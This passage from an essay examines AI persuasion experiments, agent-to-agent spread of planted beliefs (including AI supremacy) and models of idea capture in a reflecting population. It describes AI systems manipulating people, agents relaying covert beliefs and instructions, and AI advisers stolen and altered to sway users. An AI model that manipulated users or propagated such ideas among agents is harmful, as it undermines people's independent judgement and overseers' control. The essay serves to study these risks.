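| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human. The other 52% of those who talked with the AI stayed opposed or became neutral.

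The AI responded to what each person said, so even if it had persuaded every participant, this would not have shown that any single argument persuades everyone. The proposals were also ordinary questions of British policy, on which people can change their minds without giving up much else they believe. Fifteen minutes of discussing such a question is weak evidence of what years of discussion might do to someone's deepest values.

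### More claims, true or false

The coached debaters had spent about eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but this didn't significantly improve their results. When the researchers limited the AI to messages about as long as a debater's, sent after a similar delay, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

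The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, those that made more claims were more persuasive, but with diminishing returns. The increase from 12 claims to 37 was associated with an extra 4.2 points. If each further tripling added about as much, the AI would need roughly 1,500 claims per conversation to double its effect. Nobody has tested that many, but making more claims doesn't look like a promising route to universal assent.

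Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that people's sense of whether their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. Earlier experiments with 76,977 people, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), suggest that the falsehoods are a by-product. Telling one model to make things up produced more inaccurate claims but didn't make it more persuasive.

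AI systems can also persuade people towards either side of a question. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), models argued for a $15 minimum wage with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it, with broadly similar results. By the reversal test, this looks like an exploit, since the facts were the same both times. But both sides have real considerations in their favour, and someone who hears several new facts supporting one side can reasonably move towards it. A good reasoner would then move back after hearing the other side. The insensitivity to false claims is harder to justify, because a mechanism that tracked reasons would respond to whether the claims were true.

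### After the conversation ends

Most of the change fades within months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people who had talked with the AI or with human experts 5 to 10 months earlier. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The experts' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

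Repeated exposure might make up for this fading. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people who used a chatbot for everyday questions over eight weeks. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

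Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a specific proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, quiet persuasion changed the share of people who agreed with the chatbot by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation. Much of the difference arose because 40% of the quiet group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, despite changes to the platform that encouraged talk about economics. But even those who did have such a conversation moved only about 0.07 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. The quiet group was also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less keen to keep using it.

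Persuasion can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already had. With only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, the study could have missed a modest link between the two effects. The results still support treating assent and action as separate steps, since the AI got many people to act on a view they already held.

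### Telling people what the AI is doing

Two teams have in effect applied the disclosure test to persuasive AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that promoted various policies. It shifted opinions by 12.6 points when people saw no notice, and by 13.1 when a label identified it as AI. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added little information. When the notice also revealed the chatbot's goal and instructions, including the instruction to hide that goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

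In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) got a similar result with a more general notice. They warned people that AI systems can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced the change in opinion by about 48%.

The results show that the same words from the same AI can have very different effects depending on what people know about their source. They don't establish that half of the original effect came from arguments and half from exploits, because a warning can make people discount good arguments along with bad ones, and people who have read a warning may still fail to spot a false claim.

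### Ideas that pass between AI agents

Researchers can also study persuasion using AI agents instead of people. These are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools, for example by editing files and sending messages. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents to work on a shared software project. They gave one agent a belief unrelated to the project and the aim of spreading it by message. Two of the four beliefs they tested were benign, such as a devotion to the welfare of whales. The two harmful beliefs were that AI should dominate humanity and that one particular country should dominate the world.

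The researchers measured adoption from the notes each agent kept in a memory file. Another AI model scored the final notes from 0 to 3, and an agent counted as a convert only if it scored 3, meaning its notes clearly advocated the belief. This standard is more demanding than a shift of a few points on a 100-point scale, but it can miss converts who take poor notes. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, never recorded the belief about AI welfare, apparently because it didn't use the memory file properly.

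The agents communicated in one of two layouts. In the first, the original believer could message all five of the others. In the second, it could message only one agent, which could then message the rest. Beliefs spread much less in the second layout because the agent in the middle usually didn't pass them on. The researchers had selected the messages for their success in the first layout, so messages selected for the second might have done better.

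The benign beliefs spread in a wider range of models than the harmful beliefs did. The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. More capable models tended to be more resistant, with exceptions. Resistance to one message didn't guarantee resistance to another. In a second set of experiments, which used instructions to carry out particular actions, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on even harmless instructions, and the researchers found none that it would accept.

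In this second set of experiments, agents met in pairs and forgot everything between meetings except what they had written in files. Some beliefs stayed almost unchanged over ten meetings, while others changed as each agent put them into its own words. One message began as a claim that AI agents depend on American technology and civilization. Several agents later, it had become a remark about the type of computer they were running on. The altered versions could spread just as well as the originals, so a message can reach a whole chain of agents without conveying the original belief.

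A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune to them. The warning worked even when the researchers searched for messages that would overcome it. In many cases, the warned agent convinced the other agent to delete the idea from its files. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that such ideas are a real but currently limited risk.

### Variation between people and between models

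A warning removed about half of the AI's effect on people and nearly all of the spread among agents. The warning may have worked better on agents partly because developers train models to follow instructions closely, and the warning was an instruction. People also heard arguments about policy, some of them presumably good, whereas the agents received requests to pass something on, which a suspicious agent could refuse without weighing any evidence.

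The models also seem to vary more than people do. Hackenburg and colleagues divided people into 49 groups by characteristics such as age, politics and personality, and the AI was more persuasive than humans in every group, by 3.3 to 9.0 points. The belief in AI supremacy, by contrast, spread readily in some models and not at all in others.

But this compares groups of people with individual models. Agents running on the same model are near copies, so one agent's response is good evidence of how the rest will respond. A group of people of the same age or party contains many different minds, and the group's average hides their differences. Some of them may be as immovable as Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) looked at individual changes and found that most people's opinions of self-driving cars stayed the same or moved by one point on a seven-point scale after a conversation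 with an AI. People who began at either extreme were especially likely to stay near it. However, that experiment was mainly about trust, and a more determined persuader might have moved more people.

Even an agent's circumstances affected its response. Agents with no task were easier to convert than agents with work to do, mainly because the busy ones got distracted and forgot to pass the idea on. Agents were also more suspicious of messages they believed came from a social network. The experiment with quiet persuasion showed that people's circumstances matter in much the same way. A universally compelling argument would have to work on every mind, whatever state that mind was in.

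AI models and people can differ greatly in how easily they give in, so models may be poor stand-ins for people in such research. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) compares results from MakeMePay, a test in which an AI tries to talk its partner into handing over money. OpenAI had reported success rates of up to 57% when the partner was GPT-4o. The rate was 32.4% with people who had received no special training.

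### What an average can hide

An average shift of 14 points could mean that the argument moved everyone by 14 points, or that it moved one person in seven by the full 100 and nobody else at all. It could also mean that many people moved a long way towards the proposal while others moved away from it.

Yes-or-no choices have the same problem. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) divides people into four types: those who would agree anyway, those who would never agree, those the message wins over, and those it puts off. Suppose that 30% of people would sign a petition without hearing a message and 50% would sign after hearing it. The average effect is 20 percentage points whether the message won over 20% and put off nobody, or won over 50% and put off the 30% who would otherwise have signed.

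Such an average therefore can't show that a message moves nearly everyone. The number of people who still refuse is more informative. In the petition example, half of the people who heard the message didn't sign, whatever mix of types they were. Similarly, 52% of opponents didn't come to support a proposal after talking with the AI, which is direct evidence that its conversations were not irresistible.

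These results aren't evidence that no irresistible message exists. If one AI conversation in 10,000 included an argument that would move anyone by 80 points, and all the others moved people by 14, the average would rise by less than a hundredth of a point. The first two experiments with human experts included 6,489 conversations with the unrestricted AI, so there would be about a 52% chance that the argument never came up. If it came up once, the researchers would see one person change their mind dramatically. They couldn't tell whether the argument was extraordinary or the person was unusually easy to persuade, because nobody else had the same conversation.

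A deliberate search might find rare messages that ordinary conversations miss. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had models draft at least 12 versions of each reply and send the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This added about 2.3 points for openly available models and 0.6 for commercial ones. They estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive features they tested would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. This estimate covers only known techniques, so it isn't an upper limit. Choosing among a dozen drafts is also a far less extensive search than those that produced adversarial images.

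Researchers would have to show a message to a large random sample of people and count the refusals to find out whether it persuades nearly everyone. The fixed messages in these experiments fell far short of persuading everyone. Chen and colleagues found that a 30-to-60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower tuition fees at state colleges raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with AI on the same question raised it by 20.3 points.

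## Capture of a whole reflecting population by one argument

A message that fails to persuade half its audience in one hearing could still persuade a whole population that has centuries to hear it. A long reflection would last at least that long, and its participants could consult AI advisers throughout. If they all came to accept a mistaken idea before deciding what to do with other star systems, they might never correct it.

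Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has worried about this for years. He imagined software that produces the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience. Once it existed, he wrote, people couldn't join a discussion without risking "their object-level values" (the things they actually care about) "being hijacked". He also listed a scenario in which "AI-powered memetic warfare", or warfare through the spread of ideas, "makes all humans effectively insane". Daniel Kokotajlo quotes both remarks in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*. In 2025 Dai still included AI manipulation of humans, intentional or not, in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of problems he has tried to make clearer to himself and others.

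In Forethought's essay on convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse write of "epistemic black holes" that nobody can get out of. They had non-moral beliefs in mind, but getting stuck with a false one could still ruin a future. For example, people who wrongly believed that a certain computer program felt intense joy might fill galaxies with machines that feel nothing.

### The argument in premises

We can set the fear out as an argument with five premises:

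1. Some idea is potent, meaning that people tend to accept it once they consider it, whether or not it is true.
2. Someone, or some process, finds the idea.
3. The idea reaches nearly everyone.
4. Nearly everyone it reaches accepts it.
5. Those who accept it stop reconsidering, and nobody has a working way to make them start again.
6. So the idea captures the population.

Premise 4 doesn't follow from premise 1. The experiments with warnings suggest that an idea might persuade most people who meet it unprepared but fail to persuade people who know what to expect.

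Premise 2 can hold even if no one intends to manipulate people. A propagandist could test thousands of messages and keep the ones that work, but a helpful AI might do much the same by accident. Suppose users ask it for the moral arguments they would find most convincing, and its developers train it on the users' reactions. The training then rewards whatever persuades them, including mistakes that humans are bad at noticing.

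Without premise 5, the idea would only be a fashion. People might stop reconsidering because the idea includes the claim that doubters are corrupt. They might also ask their AI advisers to protect their values from change, and the advisers might screen out good objections along with manipulation. Later generations might never hear those objections.

The argument has five premises and fails if any of them is false. However, several could become true together if everybody consulted the same AI system, because that system could find the idea, deliver it, adapt it to each listener and filter out replies.

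### Why the missing universal argument is no protection

A possible mind that rejects a given argument might not belong to the reflecting population, in which case its existence does nothing to protect that population from the argument. The participants in a long reflection would be a tiny and very uniform sample of possible minds, so an argument could persuade all of them and still fail to persuade almost every other possible mind.

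A persuader could capture a whole human population even if no single argument works on everyone. If the persuader can talk to people individually, they could give each person a different argument for the same conclusion.

The idea could do its damage without persuading everyone. A majority that controls elections, schools and the training of AI systems could make irreversible choices over the objections of the rest. If power is concentrated, a few dozen people might be enough. The dissenters would not strictly be part of a captured population, but they would have to live with the same outcome.

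An exploit that has no effect on human brains might still capture people who rely on AI advisers. Kokotajlo describes a persuasion tool called an "Imperius Curse", an input that makes its target adopt a belief or a whole ideology. He presumes that it wouldn't work on humans but thinks it might work on AIs, because an attacker could steal a copy of an AI and experiment on it until something worked. The altered adviser could then persuade its users by ordinary means.

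Because no argument compels every possible reflective mind, even a correct argument may also fail to rescue a captured population. A rescuer has to start from premises that the captured people still accept. If they have come to distrust every outside source, they can follow the rescuer's argument and still reject its evidence, like the mind that considers all photographs of the Earth forgeries.

But a rescue, like a capture, can succeed without a guarantee. Rescuers might use different arguments for different people, or persuade only enough of them to reopen the question. The truth also has an advantage when new evidence keeps arriving, though this may not help much with beliefs about what is ultimately good.

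### Three small models

The numbers in these models are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real population. The models are useful mainly for showing which quantities matter.

Suppose a population has ten communities, each with a different kind of mind and its own way of weighing arguments. A false idea has a 0.5 probability of winning over each community. If the communities respond independently, the probability that all ten accept the idea is 0.5^10, or about 0.001. If all ten instead follow the recommendation of a single adviser, who has a 0.5 probability of accepting the idea, the probability that they all accept it is 0.5.

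Independence gives much less protection if the idea needs only a majority:

| Probability of persuading each community or the adviser | All ten, independently | At least six of ten, independently | All ten, through one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.0000001 | 0.006 | 0.2 |

Searching through many ideas also weakens the protection. If someone tried 1,000 different false ideas, each with an independent 0.5 chance of persuading each community, the chance that at least one would persuade all ten would be about 62%. Independence therefore protects the communities from a single false idea but not from a persistent search, unless some of them can resist nearly every idea.

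It may also be hard to tell whether the communities are independent. If there is a 10% chance that their ten advisers share a hidden weakness and so all respond the same way, the probability that all ten communities accept the idea rises from 0.1% to about 5%.

Some researchers think people are already moving towards a single adviser. *Sociopolitical Risks of AI* warns that as journalists, policymakers and citizens turn to the same AI systems for political information, the answers they get may converge on shared defaults instead of reflecting independent judgement. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a similar risk of "monocultures", in which everyone gathers information, frames problems and weighs evidence in the same way. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think people might choose AI advisers with different training and personalities, which would make both moral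 agreement and capture less likely.

**An idea that spreads like a disease.** In the standard epidemic model, people mix at random, and each person who catches a disease passes it to *R* others on average while nobody is yet immune. Now let holders of an idea spread it in the same way, and let *z* be the share of people who eventually catch it. Each person then meets the idea *Rz* times on average, so the chance of never meeting it is e^(−*Rz*). That chance must equal the share who escape, which gives

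*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*)

If *R* is 2, *z* is about 0.80, so an idea that each holder passes to two others reaches about 80% of the population, provided that it doesn't die out by chance at the start. The other 20% are susceptible too, but they escape because the people around them stopped passing it on.

Small changes in *R* matter most when *R* is close to 1. Kokotajlo writes that a tool that raised an idea's rate of replication by 10% would be "a big deal". Raising *R* from 1 to 1.1 increases an idea's reach from almost nobody to 18% of people. Raising it from 2 to 2.2 only increases its reach from 80% to 84%.

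Resistance has an equally uneven effect. If *R* is 2 but half the population would reject the idea, each holder convinces only one other person, and the idea dies out. If a quarter would reject it, it still spreads to about 44% of everyone. A warning that works on half of its audience could therefore protect nearly all of them, as long as the idea spreads only through personal contact. The warning would do much less against an AI adviser that speaks to everyone directly.

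The epidemic model counts everyone who ever adopts the idea, including those who later give it up. It therefore bears on premises 3 and 4 but not on premise 5.

Suppose 1% of the people who don't yet hold a view adopt it each year, and nobody gives it up. The share still unconverted after *t* years is 0.99^*t*, which falls to half after about 69 years and to 0.7% after 500 years.

If 1% of those who hold the view also abandon it each year, the share of holders settles at half and stays there. In general, with a conversion rate *c* and an exit rate *e*, it settles at *c*/(*c* + *e*):

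| Yearly conversion | Yearly exit | Share holding the view after 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 99% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% |

Whether a view takes over depends on how long people reflect and how often its holders abandon it, as well as on how persuasive it is. If nobody abandoned the view, a conversion rate of only 0.01% a year would leave fewer than 1% of people unconverted after 50,000 years, and people have proposed longer reflections than that. But a view that gains converts quickly will never take over if its holders abandon it just as quickly. In experiments where AI systems changed people's opinions, most of the effect faded within months, which is more like the second case.

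Open-minded people are at a disadvantage in this model. Someone who is unsure about ethics will keep listening to arguments and sometimes change their mind, while someone certain of a simple ideology can refuse to listen. If people convert to the ideology but never leave it, nearly everyone eventually holds it, even if the arguments for it are poor. This assumes that everyone can eventually be converted. If 20% of people could never accept the ideology, it would stop spreading at 80%.

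### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Sceptics doubt that any idea is persuasive enough to satisfy premise 1. They point out that few people in history could convince any listener of any claim. Famous politicians mostly rose to power once, in circumstances that suited them, and might have failed elsewhere. Hypnosis works largely because people want it to. Successful salespeople succeed in large part by finding the right customers and making many attempts.

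On this view, persuasion is more like noughts and crosses than chess, because a good player soon reaches the point where more skill makes no difference. Listeners are unpredictable, and they adapt when they notice someone trying to manipulate them. Humans have also been persuading and resisting one another for as long as they have had language, so evolution may have left less room for improvement in persuasion than in mathematics, which our ancestors had little need for.

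People can also ignore arguments. Kokotajlo quotes a writer, Benquo, who wondered whether most people already treat taking arguments at face value as "a security vulnerability". They might dismiss clever reasoning and ask instead whether the speaker seems friendly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people will often be unmoved even by good arguments from a wiser version of themselves. *Beware Epistemic Collapse* reports that the pair list both super-persuasion and stubborn resistance to valid arguments among the ways superintelligence could disrupt collective decisions. People who ignore all arguments are hard to capture, but they are also hard to persuade when they are wrong.

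One reply is that an AI could outdo the best human persuaders by imitating whichever one suited each listener. A preacher may have an extraordinary hold on some listeners and little effect on others, whom a different preacher may move. The reply is plausible, but the AI would need to know which approach to use, and a listener who noticed a failed attempt might become more suspicious of the next one.

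Capture doesn't depend on extraordinary persuasion. Suppose a mayor has an AI adviser that has been right for years about budgets, floods and elections. One day it tells her, wrongly, that a scientist who disagrees with it is unreliable. She has good reason to trust it, and when she looks for opposing views, the same adviser chooses and summarizes what she reads. She would believe the claim mostly because she trusts the adviser, even if no single message was irresistible.

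Social pressure can also replace persuasion, as it did when the Mormon Church gave up polygamy. But people who conform under pressure may keep private doubts, and a few open dissenters might lead many others to dissent. Capture would be more likely to last if the pressure continued until the people who remembered the doubts had died.

Kokotajlo thinks that persuasion tools will probably improve gradually, that defences will improve too, and that the overall damage to collective reasoning won't be massive. But he gave a 5% chance that the problem could matter more than the traditional problem of aligning AI with human goals. He worries that even a modest decline in collective reasoning could make a society worse at solving its other problems. He also expects bigger ideologies to have more data and money to build such tools, which could leave the world with fewer, stronger ones.

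Defenders would have AI too. If an attacker's system can predict that a message will lead people to believe X, an equally good defensive system can predict it and warn them. But a sound argument for X would also lead people to believe X, so the defender has to know whether they should believe it, while the attacker can measure success by checking whether they do. The defender can look for false statements of fact, but in philosophy people often disagree about what counts as a mistake.

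The defences might also come too late. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI may become able to interfere with a society's collective reasoning before anyone can use AI to govern that interference competently. They also note that AI advisers could be sycophantic and confirm what their users already think. Kobi Hackenburg and David Rand, whose experiments showed both the power of AI persuasion and the value of warnings, co-wrote *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), which describes advances in AI as a risk to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs.

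The case for a limit on persuasion counts strongly against the idea that one argument could quickly convert the whole world. It counts much less against slow capture, because such a limit restricts only how fast people adopt a view, and slow capture also depends on how often they leave it.

### Telling capture from convergence on the truth

In a survey, a population that has found the truth looks the same as one captured by a mistake. In both, nearly everyone agrees, people are confident, and few change their minds. The tests for an exploit help with a particular message, but by the time observers look at a whole population, nobody may remember which messages persuaded it. Observers can still ask how people arrived at the view, how they treat objections to it, and whether they could still change their minds.

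Agreement is better evidence if people reached it by independent routes. Suppose a true idea has a 90% chance of winning over each of the ten communities and a false one has a 50% chance. If the communities are independent, their unanimous agreement multiplies the odds that the idea is true by (0.9/0.5)^10, or about 357. If all ten follow one adviser, it multiplies the odds by only 1.8. Observers who mistake one adviser for ten independent judges will be far too confident.

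A reflecting population could create independent routes on purpose. It could keep some communities out of contact for a few generations and compare their conclusions, or have each of them hear the arguments in a different order. Forethought has discussed a version for AI, in which systems are given different "epistemic constitutions", or principles for forming beliefs, and checked for convergence. Systems with different constitutions could still share training data and therefore mistakes. And if developers reject systems whose moral conclusions seem weird, the remaining systems may agree only because of that selection.

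*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* describes how AI systems may learn from material that other AI systems have written. An early mistake could then appear in many sources that seem independent, so observers need to trace where a claim began before they count its sources.

The fact that few people abandon a view isn't a reliable sign that an argument has captured them. Almost nobody who understands the proof that two odd numbers add up to an even one stops believing it. How people respond to objections is a better indicator. In a healthy population, people can state the best objections fairly, critics keep their jobs and their audience, and holders of the view can say what would change their minds. Observers could also test for capture by circulating deliberately flawed arguments for the accepted view. If people accept these as readily as sound ones, their agreement doesn't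 depend on the quality of the reasons, although the view might still be true.

The observers may share the population's blind spots, and a captured population could convince itself that it was treating its critics fairly. It would help to write down the tests, and what would count as failing them, before the idea spreads, so that later generations could notice if they were tempted to change the standard. They could still decide, perhaps correctly, that their ancestors had chosen it badly.

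Reversibility limits the harm done by a mistaken view, though it doesn't reveal whether the view is true. A society that preserves its records, tolerates dissenting communities and puts off permanent decisions can recover from a mistake that lasts a thousand years. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, which would leave more time to deliberate with the help of advanced AI. Dai argues more generally that decision-makers and their advisers may all fail to see important problems, so it is very risky to make a momentous decision just because the visible problems look solved.

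Waiting also has risks. Any agreement to wait needs someone to enforce it, and the enforcers could become the small group whose capture matters most. A population could also become so attached to keeping its options open that it never used them. The idea that it is always too early to decide could itself spread and become hard to give up.
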